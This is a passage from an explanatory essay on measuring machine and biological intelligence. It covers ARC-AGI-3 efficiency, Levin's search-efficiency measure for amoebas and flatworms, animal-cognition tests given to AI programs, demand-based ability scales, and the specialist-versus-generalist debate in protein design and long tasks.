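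That ratio somewhat overstates Astra's relative cost, because its attempts nearly always succeeded and people's often didn't. People succeeded in 42% of attempts on the public games, so at $12.78 an attempt, each finished game cost about $30, plus the $5 bonus that ARC Prize paid for a success. By this measure, Astra costs about ten times as much per finished game, and the gap would be smaller if people failed more often on the harder games that Astra played.

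Measuring efficiency by energy use would give yet another result. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity to run a human brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent. It doesn't give a figure for Astra's energy use, and the price of a commercial model covers much more than electricity, so the brain's electricity cost can't be compared directly with Astra's price.

Chollet listed some of these alternatives in 2019. A measure could reward economical use of computing, time or energy, or reward learning without taking dangerous risks. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper uses the number of moves to represent them all, on the grounds that fewer moves mean less data and less exposure to hazards. Whether that is the right choice depends on the task. In a laboratory where every experiment takes a week, it makes sense to spend hundreds of dollars on computing to avoid one wasted trial. Where mistakes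 do no harm, a cheap system that finds the answer by trial and error may be the better choice.

The move count also leaves out most of what Chollet's formula was meant to include. It measures a system's experience within a game, but not what the system knew beforehand. The designers tried to make prior knowledge irrelevant by using only basic concepts and hiding the test games, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised them. But a model could still have practised on thousands of other games about exploring and guessing goals, which would make it more like learner C than learner A. People also have years of practice from childhood play and video games, and nobody has measured that either.

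To save money, ARC Prize also stops a model on any level once it has made five times as many moves as the human baseline. It considers the effect on scores negligible, because a level completed that slowly would earn at most 4%. But a model has to complete each level to reach the next. In a five-level game, a system that took six times the baseline number of moves on the first level and then matched the baseline on the other four would score 93.5% without the limit. With the limit, it would score nothing if being stopped ends its game. The rule can therefore hide a kind of adaptability, in which a system starts slowly but then understands the game completely.

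### Beyond closed games

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it published its human data, it wrote that AGI did not yet exist and cited the data as evidence. Astra closed the gap that the data showed between AI and humans within months, but ARC Prize still does not call Astra AGI.

ARC Prize's position is consistent, because it said at launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove that a system was an AGI. A system that can't learn these games as efficiently as people lacks something that people have, but one that can may still lack other things. ARC Prize points out that the games have a narrow format, fixed rules with no element of chance, and definite goals. Work outside a test often has none of these features. Someone starting a business, for instance, has to decide what would count as success and may never find out whether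 another plan would have done better.

But no result on such a test could show that a system has reached the goal. ARC Prize describes its series of tests as a way to measure the remaining gap between AI and people, and accepts that each new version has to test for that gap somewhere else. It had not named a successor test when it published Astra's results in September, but it was considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI.

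## Measuring intelligence in cells and animals

At least two people have finished every game in ARC-AGI-3. Its reference point is human ability, so it is a poor test for comparing an amoeba with a flatworm. Some biologists who look for intelligence in such creatures use chance as the reference point instead. Psychologists who study animals have also developed many tests that need no words, and AI researchers now give versions of them to machines.

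### The same goal by different means

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, defines intelligence in *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* as "the ability to reach the same goal by different means", an idea he takes from the psychologist William James. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, which sets out his framework, gives the example of a dog that wants something on the other side of a fence. A dog that only moves closer will get stuck at the fence, because going round it means moving away from the goal for a while.

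Levin thinks living things also solve problems in spaces other than physical space. A space here is a set of possible states. For example, if we plot the activity of two genes on two axes, a cell's state is a point that moves when either gene's activity changes. *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition* describes such changes as navigation when they lead towards states the system prefers. Body shapes form another space, and a flatworm that regrows its head moves from one point in that space to another.

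### How much better than chance

Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, turn this account into a measure. A researcher first has to specify the states a system can be in, the moves it can make, the moves that are impossible, how good each state is and how far ahead the system can look. The researcher then estimates two costs, in time, energy or some other unit. The blind cost is the average cost of reaching the goal by choosing at random among the possible moves. The agent cost is the average cost when the organism uses its own method. The measure is

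search efficiency = log₁₀(blind cost / agent cost)

Chis-Ciure and Levin score an organism's search efficiency with K (not Kolmogorov complexity), the base-10 logarithm of the number of steps blind search takes divided by the number the organism takes. If blind search takes 1,000,000 steps and the organism takes 100, the ratio is 10,000 and K is 4. A score of 0 means the organism does no better than blind search, and each extra point means it is ten times as efficient.

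Their first estimate is for *Dictyostelium*, an amoeba that follows a chemical signal to food. They assume the food is 100 micrometres away, about ten times the length of the cell. Without a signal, the cells wander at a rate of 30 to 40 square micrometres a minute. Dividing the square of the distance by this rate gives a blind time of 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. A cell that follows the signal takes about 100 seconds, so it is 150 to 200 times as efficient and scores 2.2 to 2.3. Another common formula for random walks halves the blind time and lowers the score to about 1.9 to 2.0.

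The second estimate uses a 2019 experiment by Emmons-Bell and colleagues on the flatworm *Dugesia japonica*. About 83% of the worms lost their heads within three days in water with barium chloride, which disrupts electrical signals between cells. By day 37 they had grown new heads that tolerated barium, although their evolution had not prepared them for it. About 2,700 of the worm's 138,026 known gene sequences were more active or less active in the new heads.

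Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that the worm needed to change ten particular genes out of those 2,700. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten. They also assume that 100,000 stem cells each try one new combination every 30 hours, roughly the time a cell takes to divide. Trying every combination once would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds, far longer than the age of the universe. The worms took 3.2 million seconds, so their score is about 21. The paper also calls the saving "ten-billion-fold", which would be a score of only 10, but its figures give about 21.

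### What changes the score

According to Chis-Ciure and Levin, the measure automatically adjusts for task difficulty, because a harder task takes more effort both for the agent and for a random search. Their amoeba formula shows that the adjustment is incomplete. If the food were 1,000 micrometres away, the direct trip would take ten times as long, but the random one a hundred times as long. The score would rise from about 2.2 to 3.2 for the same cell using the same method.

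The flatworm's score depends even more on the assumptions. The first row below is the published estimate, and the others change one assumption at a time.

| What the blind search has to find | Score |
|---|---|
| Ten genes out of 2,700 | 21 |
| Ten genes out of 2,700, and whether to turn each one up or down | 24 |
| Ten genes out of all 138,026 sequences | 38 |
| Two genes out of 2,700 | 0.1 |

Chis-Ciure and Levin consider ten genes a very conservative number, since so many genes changed. But some of those changes may not have helped. Blocking one type of ion channel removes the worms' resistance to barium, which shows that the channel matters but not how many other genes are needed. If two genes were enough, the worms did barely better than chance.

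In the blind search, finding nine of the right ten genes is also no better than finding none. If each correct change helped the worm a little, a worm with 100,000 cells could try all 2,700 genes separately in one 30-hour cycle, keep the best change and start again. After ten cycles, or 12.5 days, it would have all ten. This simple rule would score almost 22 against the published baseline, so a very high score doesn't require a sophisticated method.

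Researchers also have to decide what the goal is. They can alter the electrical pattern in a flatworm's body so that it still has one head but regenerates with two after an injury, and does the same after later injuries. This worm fails every time if the goal is a normal body, but succeeds every time if the goal is the body that its electrical pattern specifies.

Even a ball rolling down a hill reaches the bottom much faster than a random walk would, so it would score well if someone called the bottom its goal. Levin's verbal definition can exclude the ball, because a wall across the slope would stop it for good, but the formula doesn't require any such obstacle. Testers could add one and repeat the measurement, which would be closer to what James had in mind.

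### The authors' answer and their critics

Chis-Ciure and Levin accept that goals depend on the observer and that their measure is "only as good as the null model", the random walk that serves as a blind baseline. They require this walk to have the same possible moves and costs as the organism. They also argue that the measure is useful because it makes researchers state their assumptions. This is a fair defence, since anyone can redo the flatworm calculation with two genes. But they also want to compare amoebas, flatworms and brains on one scale, and stating the assumptions doesn't make a value of 2 in one space comparable with a value of 21 in another.

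They judge whether a system really has a goal by whether describing it that way helps researchers predict it, control it or discover something new. Levin and Resnik (2026) defend the same approach in *Mind Everywhere*. The two-headed flatworms support it to some extent, because researchers who treat the electrical pattern as a stored target can change the pattern and predict how many heads will grow.

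In 2018, before the measure appeared, the philosopher Fred Adams argued that cells don't have cognition in the full sense, which requires the ability to represent things and to misrepresent them. Sims, in *A Continuum of Intentionality*, discusses the related worry that biological definitions of cognition are too broad. Chis-Ciure and Levin reply that the flatworm's electrical pattern represents a future body, not the present one, and that tissues can misread such patterns. They also concede that search efficiency alone doesn't establish cognition in Adams's sense.

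Other critics doubt the evidence that cells without nervous systems can learn. A 2021 review by Loy and colleagues found that experiments on associative learning in single-celled organisms had clear limits and that others had failed to replicate some of them. According to *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary*, these sceptics see no conclusive proof that such "learning" resembles what cognitive scientists study. Their doubts matter less for search efficiency, which doesn't require learning. An amoeba gets full credit for following a signal even if it inherited that skill, which Wang would call instinct. The flatworm's response to barium is much closer to adaptation, but the formula treats the two the same way.

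### Detours and hidden objects

Researchers have used animal experiments to test machines. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) introduced a simulated arena in which a program takes the place of a laboratory animal. The program sees the arena from its own position and moves through it to collect coloured spheres that stand for food. Touching a green sphere earns points and ends the task, while touching a red one ends it in failure. The program also loses points as time passes.

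Researchers can rebuild classic experiments using walls, ramps, tunnels and movable blocks. In a detour task, the food may be behind a transparent barrier, so the program has to turn away from food it can see, like the dog at the fence. In a hidden-object task, the food rolls behind a wall, and the program must act as though the food still exists. The hardest tasks require using an object as a tool, for example pushing a block to reach food.

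The 300 tasks are divided into ten levels, and each task has three versions. Developers entered more than 60 programs in a 2019 competition. They knew which objects could appear but hadn't seen the tasks, so they couldn't train their programs on them.

Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, gave 40 of the tasks to children aged 6 to 10 as an online game. They compared 52 children with 30 programs from the competition, after excluding any child or program that couldn't do basic navigation. On average, the children earned 61% of the available points and the programs 34%. The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen program would outscore a randomly chosen child, counting a tie as half.

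| Level | Chance that the program scores higher |
|---|---|
| Finding food in the open | 35% |
| Choosing the better food | 43% |
| Getting around obstacles | 3% |
| Avoiding dangerous areas | 17% |
| Working out where food must be | 13% |
| Coping with new colours and surfaces | 10% |
| Moving while the lights go out | 19% |
| Remembering hidden objects | 5% |
| Comparing quantities | 14% |
| Using objects as tools | 25% |

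The differences on the first two levels were not statistically significant. The programs came closer to the children again on tool use, but only because both did badly. Children of different ages did about equally well, and their scores seemed to depend more on experience with video games than on age. Some of the gap between children and programs may therefore reflect skill with the controls. The children also had twice as much time for each task, to allow for slower reactions.

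The programs' mistakes are more informative than their average scores. They did much worse at simply walking to food when the walls and floor were an unusual colour. The competition's winner could get around a Y-shaped barrier from one side but failed when it and the food swapped places. A program that understood detours wouldn't be affected by either change.

### Newer programs and language models

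Training on the test itself helped less than one might expect. In *The Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2025) trained two general learning programs for 25 million steps each on one version of all 300 tasks. Dreamer-v3, which learns a world model, would have come 25th out of 64 in the competition, two places above a program with a few hand-written rules. PPO, the other trained program, would have come 61st, one place below a program that moved at random. The competition's winner was also a version of PPO, but it had 70 million steps of specially designed training, so these placings reflect the training as well as the learning method.

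In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) gave the same 40 tasks as the children's study to three language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models solved some of the simplest tasks but did worse than the children overall. The models also had worse controls. A model wrote short commands such as "turn 180 degrees" and received one picture after each batch, so it could turn past the food without seeing it. It also started every task with no memory of the previous ones, whereas the children could learn from one task to the next. These results are weak evidence about today's models, which are far more capable.

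*CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) tested much newer models on a different set of animal tasks, nine rodent experiments turned into maps made of text characters. The instructions explained how to move and gave general advice, such as repeating whatever earned a reward, but didn't reveal the goal of any task. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 86.7% of the time, compared with 78.9% for rodents and 38% for random moves. In a maze with eight arms, where the subject has to remember which arms it has already visited, Opus 4.7 succeeded every time, compared with about 70% for rodents and 10% for the best of the smaller, openly available models.

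However, the comparison with rodents is weak. No rodent took these versions of the tests, so Bugaud estimated their success rates from published experiments that used other procedures and measures. The models also had information that a rodent lacks. The text map marks the platform with a symbol, while in a real water maze the platform is hidden below the surface.

The scoring also favoured the models. Each model tried every task in three views, and only the best view counted. Most of the leading models had ten attempts per view. With that many attempts, a model with a true success rate of 80% in all three views would average about 90% by luck. That gain of about ten points is larger than Opus 4.7's lead over the rodents. The improvement over older and smaller models is much better supported, since the same rule applied to them.

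### What an animal standard gains

Animals can't follow spoken instructions or explain their answers, so researchers design tests that require neither. A machine can't pass a well-designed test of this kind by repeating something it has read. In *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, Voudouris (2025) argues that tests made for people can overestimate or underestimate a machine's ability, and that animal researchers have dealt with similar problems for decades.

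One way to separate an ability from a trick that looks like it is to vary the task. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) applies this to memory for hidden objects, using 30 artificial test subjects. Some, called "Fraudsters", behave as if they have this ability but don't. Others have the ability but fail some tasks because of an unrelated weakness. For example, a program that always goes to the last place it saw food will find food that stops just behind a wall, but not food that keeps rolling. A single success rate can't distinguish it from a program that remembers the food but steers badly.

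Comparing several species also makes it easier to see which abilities occur together. A crow can solve some problems with tools but can't read, so a tool-use test that requires reading would underestimate the crow, and perhaps a robot too. But a score relative to rodents still has a ceiling, as does a score relative to people.

A comparison with chance doesn't have this ceiling, and it would be easier to make in a simulated arena than with a living worm. The software specifies the possible moves, the obstacles and the goal, so researchers could measure both costs in Chis-Ciure and Levin's formula instead of estimating them. The Animal-AI software already includes a program that moves at random, and in arenas where that program eventually reaches the food, the average time it takes is the blind cost.

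## Scales built from what tasks demand

A weightlifter can report a result as a percentile or in kilograms. The percentile depends on who else is lifting, so the same 100 kg lift might beat 95% of the public but only 5% of the competitors at a championship. Percentiles also can't distinguish between two lifters who both beat everyone in the comparison group, even if one lifts 20 kg more than the other.

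IQ scores and Google DeepMind's percentiles measure performance relative to people, so they have both problems. A demand scale, like a scale in kilograms, doesn't depend on how any population performs. It rates each task by how much it requires of anyone who attempts it, and rates each system by the hardest tasks it can usually complete.

### Rating the questions

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, built 18 such scales for written questions. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes, which can make it harder without requiring more of any ability.

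Each scale has a rubric that describes levels from 0 to 5+ with examples. For spatial reasoning, copying text between documents is level 0, predicting where a thrown ball will land in a light wind is level 3, and writing assembly instructions for a complex machine is level 5. Most of the knowledge scales follow stages of education, from elementary school at level 1 to graduate study at level 5.

Each question gets a separate rating on every scale. In one puzzle, the solver is given four facts about how five groups, A to E, overlap (for example, that nothing in C is also in D) and must work out how A and E are related. The puzzle could be rated level 4 for logical reasoning but level 0 for understanding other minds.

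The language model GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 existing tests. To check its ratings, five people rated a sample of 900 questions, three to a question, and settled their larger disagreements in discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good. According to a 2025 version of the paper by Zhou and colleagues, all five raters co-wrote the study, so the check doesn't show that outsiders would read the rubrics the same way.

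### From success curves to a profile

Zhou and colleagues gave the questions to 15 language models. For each model and scale, they plotted the success rate at each level, leaving out any question that was more demanding on another scale. They then fitted a falling S-shaped curve to these rates. The model's ability on that scale is roughly the level at which the curve crosses 50%, and its abilities on all 18 scales make up its profile.

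Llama-3.1-405B, for example, answered 62% of the selected natural science questions correctly, and its ability was 4.3. If the testers had included each level-5 question 500 times, its average score would have fallen below 40%, but its ability would still have been 4.3.

Suppose a system passes half of the level-3 reasoning questions and 10% of those at level 4. A curve that fits both results is

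P(success at level l) = 1 / (1 + 9^(l − 3))

Each extra level divides the odds of success by nine.

| Reasoning level | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 2 | 90% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 10% |
| 5 | 1% |

The system should have about a 90% chance of correctly answering a new question that demands level-2 reasoning and less of everything else. If the question also requires level-5 knowledge of tax law, and the system's ability in that area is 3 with an equally steep curve, its chance falls to about 1%. The profile predicts the failure and points to missing knowledge rather than poor reasoning as the cause.

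These scales can explain why tests that supposedly measure the same thing give very different results. A small DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, a set of olympiad problems also meant to test mathematical reasoning. The model's ability was 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. A typical GSM8K problem demands level 2 in quantitative reasoning and level 1 in logical reasoning, while the olympiad problems demand around 4 and sometimes 5.

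But 13.3% is lower than we would expect from any one of those abilities alone, probably because an olympiad problem makes several high demands at once. A model with an even chance of meeting each of three unrelated demands would meet all three only one time in eight.

*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, an analysis from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, identifies a related flaw. A system with an ability of 6 in mathematics and 1 in biology will probably fail a question that needs level-4 mathematics and level-3 biology, because of the biology. But the method counts the failure against the system's mathematics and leaves the question out of its biology score.

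### Predicting success on new questions

Zhou and colleagues made their main predictions by training a separate program for each model, not by reading the profiles directly. Each program used the ratings of past questions to learn when its model tended to fail. It also used the chance of guessing the right answer.

They then paired questions the model got right with questions it got wrong, and measured how often the program had predicted a higher chance of success for the question the model got right. Guessing would give 50%. The averages below give more weight to the better models.

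| What the predictor uses | Familiar tests | Unseen tasks | Unseen tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 83.9% | 81.0% | 74.7% |
| Question text, with a fine-tuned Llama model | 84.0% | 78.8% | 69.2% |
| Averaged word features | 80.5% | 74.0% | 48.0% |

The Llama predictor did equally well on familiar tests, but lost more of its accuracy on unseen ones. This is good evidence that the ratings capture something that different tests have in common. The predictions are still far from certain, and were weaker for some of the strongest models. For OpenAI's o1, the figure on unseen tests was 71.0%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of questions hard enough to make such models fail.

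Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research, reports about 88% accuracy for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B and describes the method as working on unfamiliar tasks. That figure seems to come from the familiar tests, where the paper's results for the two models were 88.2% and 87.0%. On unseen tests, they were 82.6% and 81.8%.

### A scale without a ceiling, and a test with one

The test, called ADeLe, is still at version 1.0, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*. The Policy Lab analysed 21 models, none from Anthropic's Claude family, and found steady progress, with the best models past level 5 on every scale. Microsoft mentions results for GPT-5, but nobody seems to have published profiles of the leading models of late 2026.

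Those profiles would be hard to trust. The scale can continue past 5, but version 1.0 has no questions rated above that level, so it can't show how much more a system could manage. To complete the curves, Zhou and colleagues assume that success falls to zero at level 20, and they give this assumption half the weight in the fit. An estimated ability of 7 therefore depends heavily on that assumption. They have proposed a second rubric that would divide the 5+ category into levels from 5 to 10+.

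### Capability and generality

The profiles show which abilities a system has, but two systems with the same ability can still fail in different ways. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) measure this difference in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*. They call a system general if it succeeds at nearly every task up to some level of difficulty and fails only on harder ones.

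They begin with the same kind of curve, where ψ(h) is the success rate at difficulty h. The measure is

capability: Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

spread: S = √(2M − Ψ²), where M = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh

generality: Γ = 1 / S

Capability is the area under the curve. M is larger when more of the successes are on difficult tasks. For a given capability, a system that fails easy tasks and passes hard ones has a larger M, so its spread is larger and its generality is lower.

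Here are two imaginary systems with the same average score.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Success at difficulty 0–1 | 50% | 100% |
| Success at difficulty 1–2 | 50% | 75% |
| Success at difficulty 2–3 | 50% | 25% |
| Success at difficulty 3–4 | 50% | 0% |
| Average score | 50% | 50% |
| Capability Ψ | 2 | 2 |
| M | 4 | 2.25 |
| Spread S | 2 | 0.71 |
| Generality Γ | 0.5 | 1.41 |

System A might have mastered half of the topics and know nothing about the rest. Knowing a task's difficulty helps a user predict whether System B will succeed, but not whether System A will.

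Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found a real case like A when they compared how well 48 people and 12 programs continued series of letters. Two programs that looked for arithmetic patterns were very capable but less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series with such patterns but failed on simple series of other types.

High generality doesn't require high capability, so a system that can do only easy things may still be very general. High generality also doesn't require a wide range of tasks. On the test of small worlds where Q-learning matched 20 people, Q-learning was more general than the people because it succeeded more consistently on the easier worlds. This doesn't show that it could do any other kind of task.

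The result also depends on how researchers measure difficulty. When the team compared 419 programs that identify iris flowers, a neural network was the most capable under one measure and a much simpler statistical method under another. The most general program also differed between the two measures.

### How much of the scale is human

A system's score on a demand scale doesn't depend on how other people or models do on the test. People still had a large part in making these scales. Zhou and colleagues chose abilities that matter for many human activities and that people can understand. They drew on research into animals and machines as well as people, and didn't assume that abilities correlate as they do in humans. But they admit in the paper's supplement that all such lists of abilities are "culture-laden".

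The levels were also based on human performance. In the 2025 version, Zhou and colleagues noticed that roughly one person in 10^(l − 1) could answer a knowledge question at level l, which means one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. They then used this pattern as a rule of thumb for every scale.

This is less of a problem than scoring by rank. A manufacturer could make a set of weights so that each could be lifted by only a tenth as many people as the one before. The weights would stay the same whoever lifted them, and they could still measure a crane's strength.

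However, a question that is harder for people may be easier for a machine, whereas a heavier bar is harder for every lifter. The 15 language models generally succeeded less often as the demands rose, so the scales' order of difficulty seems to suit them reasonably well. But these models all learned from human writing, and the scales might not suit a machine that didn't.

The steps between levels also seem to be uneven. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, estimated how many people in the world could answer questions at each level. Moving up one level divided that number by about 32 on the scale for time and about 5 on the scale for knowledge, but made almost no difference on the scale for comprehension. Reaching level 4 may therefore be much rarer on one scale than on another.

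These estimates are rough, because Romero and colleagues had language models adjust the results of particular groups to represent everyone. They checked the method by predicting a whole sample's results from one part of it. The average error was 3 to 4 percentage points on a reasoning test. It was 12 to 16 points on an international school test, where the adjusted results also matched the true pattern less closely than the unadjusted ones.

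A demand scale can rely less on people than this. For the letter series, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues calculated difficulty using Levin's measure of program length and running time, as in the anytime test. People still chose the letter series, but they didn't set the difficulty levels. Such calculations are much harder for a question about law or other people's feelings, which is why Zhou and colleagues used written rubrics.

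### Ability now and speed of learning

An ability profile doesn't show how much training a system needed to reach its level, just as the weight someone can lift doesn't show whether they trained for six months or ten years. One of the 18 scales covers forming new concepts from examples, but only within a single question. The scale for unusual questions can help identify memorised answers, since a system that relies on them should do much worse on unfamiliar questions with otherwise similar demands. Neither scale measures how much practice a system needs to improve.

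Hernández-Orallo and colleagues distinguish actual ability from the potential to learn. Their formulas can apply to both, but their experiments measured only actual ability.

Testers could measure learning by profiling a system before and after a fixed amount of practice. If two systems both start at level 2 in an unfamiliar subject, and the same 100 examples take one to level 3.5 and the other to 2.5, the first has learned more from them. This comparison doesn't require a human score. It works best for systems that start at the same level, because a gain from 2 to 3 may not equal a gain from 4 to 5.

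## What aiming for adaptability would change in AI research

A laboratory that followed the SAI proposal would stop trying to build one model for everything. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* recommends specialist models, world models, and a wider variety of designs than the field has now. Its main example of a successful specialist dates from 2021, and general models have changed a lot since then.

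### Proteins and laundry

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a shape which largely determines what the protein does. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids. Its developers trained it on known protein structures and designed the whole network around predicting them. The 2021 version was far more accurate than earlier methods, but it couldn't do unrelated tasks such as writing a letter or playing chess.

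The SAI paper gives two main reasons to expect specialists like this to outperform generalists. Computing power is limited, so whatever a developer uses on laundry isn't available for proteins. Training on several tasks can also cause negative transfer, in which learning one task makes a model worse at another because the two need different values for the same internal settings. The paper compares this with ecology, where a generalist species has traits for several habitats but never the best set for any one of them. The comparison is loose because a developer can make room for a second skill by enlarging the model, an option a species doesn't have.

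The paper also allows that a combined system might match the protein specialist if it "internally recovers specialization", for example by using separate parts for separate tasks. But its users would then have one AI for both proteins and laundry, so this exception largely contradicts the slogan.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (24 November 2026) directly challenges the slogan. OpenAI's general models designed new proteins by reasoning and writing ordinary code. In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins to bind to five chosen targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and picked which candidates to make. The protein company Onava tested 322 of them, and 35 bound (10.9%). The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported 19%, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型*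 (2026) notes.

Those two rates come from separate experiments, and the choice of target matters a great deal. Of the 35 successes reported in oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), 18 were for a single target and only one was for another. Whether the specialised program or the general model did better depended on the task.

| Task | OpenAI's models | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
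| Small proteins that bound in the laboratory | 10.9% (GPT-6.2, with specialised help) | 19% (RFdiffusion, separate experiment) |
| Building a protein around a fixed fragment | 43.7% (unreleased internal model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Building a protein with a given overall fold | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Fitting a small molecule to a protein | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |

Only the first row comes from a laboratory. OpenAI acknowledges that its models may have memorised parts of some of the computer tests. OpenAI's earlier *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* also warned that computer tests of protein models are often of limited value, because a better score may not mean a more useful protein. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion at designing three-dimensional shapes, so the leading model in the second row is one that the public can't use.

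The general models are weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, which is AlphaFold's task, so the specialist still seems to be ahead on the SAI paper's own example. The paper accepts that developers will need to know less about proteins as computing power grows, but it predicts that a system will still benefit from concentrating on them. That prediction has done badly on neighbouring tasks, where OpenAI's internal model beat programs that concentrated on proteins, although it did not. oaoage reports that the models used knowledge of mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology in their designs, which is the reverse of negative transfer.

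General models from another company, Anthropic, have had higher success rates in the laboratory. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), between 22% and 35% of Claude's designs bound to their targets, compared with 10–15% in a typical project, and Claude succeeded on 14 of 15 targets. How much credit the general model deserves depends on how much of the work existing protein software did. The results were uneven. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, none of 90 designs for one unusually smooth protein bound, and Anthropic didn't know why a less capable model succeeded on another target where a stronger one failed.

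### Where the specialisation happens

Developers can specialise a system by training it on one subject, as OpenAI did with GPT-Rosalind, a version of its general model tuned for the life sciences. According to heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind*, it outperformed the ordinary GPT-5.4 on six of eleven tasks in a test of literature review and experiment planning. That is a modest gain for a specialised model tested on its own subject. OpenAI's earlier protein model, GPT-4b micro, was also built from a general model. A comment in Hacker News' *Accelerating life sciences research* quotes the company as saying that it started with a scaled-down GPT-4o, to make use of what that model had already learned, and then trained it further. This looks much more like a broad learner adapting to a subject than like AlphaFold, which began with proteins.

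Specialisation can also happen inside a single model. Many large models contain a set of smaller networks and send each piece of text to only a few of them. The SAI paper treats this design as an admission that one set of shared settings can't do everything. But the networks needn't divide the work by subjects that people would recognise. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), Mistral AI's paper on its own model of this type, found no obvious link between a text's topic and the networks that handled it. Such a model may have no protein-specific part that someone could take out and use alone.

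A third possibility is a general model that uses specialist tools, as GPT-6.2 did in the laboratory experiment. GPT-Rosalind can use more than 50 scientific tools and data sources. General models can also make such tools. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that GPT-5.6 Sol excelled at reproducing published biological AI tools and running protein-design projects.

The SAI paper recommends combining specialists into larger systems, with engineers designing how the specialists work together. In these examples, a general model does much of the coordinating, and it can also do unrelated work, such as a laundry business's accounts. OpenAI could test what the general model contributes by repeating the binding experiment twice, first with a simple script in place of GPT-6.2, then with GPT-6.2 also doing the specialised models' work.

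### Specialists and generalists in mathematics

Specialised systems can lose their lead quickly, as happened in mathematics. In 2024 Google DeepMind tested two of them on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AlphaProof had learned by trying to prove or disprove millions of statements in Lean, a programming language that checks each step of a proof, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Together they solved four of the six problems, but people had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later a version of Gemini, Google's general model, solved five of that year's six problems, working in ordinary language and within the contest's limit of four and a half hours.

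That version of Gemini was a broad model, but its preparation also made it partly a specialist. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, the company had given it extra training on theorem-proving data, a collection of good solutions to study, and some hints on how to approach olympiad problems.

The same caution applies to the research-level proofs of 2026. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution came from an internal language model that is not a descendant of AlphaProof, so a laboratory evidently doesn't need a separate theorem-proving system for such work. If most of the model's later training was mathematics, the solution is evidence for broad learning followed by specialisation, but if mathematics was a small part, the case for generalists is much stronger. OpenAI has disclosed which model wrote the proof and which one checked it, but this doesn't settle how much of the training was mathematics.

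### One error in a thousand

The SAI paper also argues that language models are a poor basis for long tasks. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each depends on what it has already written. According to the paper, errors therefore grow exponentially with length. It refers to a slide from a 2024 lecture by LeCun, which gives the formula

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

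where e is the chance of an error at each step and n is the number of steps. With an error rate of 0.1%, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Over 10,000 steps it is about one in 22,000.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that every step carries the same risk of error regardless of earlier steps, and that the model never corrects its errors, so a single one ruins the result. Changing either assumption makes a large difference.

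| How errors behave, at an average rate of 0.1% a step | Chance that 1,000 steps end correctly |
|---|---|
| Independent, never corrected | 37% |
| Independent, nine in ten corrected | 90% |
| Independent, 99 in 100 corrected | 99% |
| Never corrected, but all fall in 5% of attempts | 95% |

One error can also make later errors more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha and colleagues (2025) gave language models long but simple tasks and found that a model made more mistakes when its context contained its own earlier mistakes. Making the models larger didn't fix this, but letting them reason before answering greatly reduced it.

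Even taken literally, the formula doesn't limit how long a task can be. At an error rate of 0.1% per step, a model has an even chance of finishing 693 steps. Cutting the error rate to a tenth of that, 0.01%, raises the number of steps about tenfold, to 6,931.

Most recent results come from tasks where the model can correct its mistakes. In a long proof, one false step invalidates the proof, as the formula assumes, but a proof checker such as Lean rejects the step and the model can try another. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, which leading models now almost always finish, the screen shows the effect of every move. These results show that language models can do long tasks when something reveals their errors. They are weaker evidence about tasks such as planning a company's next five years, where a bad assumption in the first week may not become apparent until the company has run out of money.

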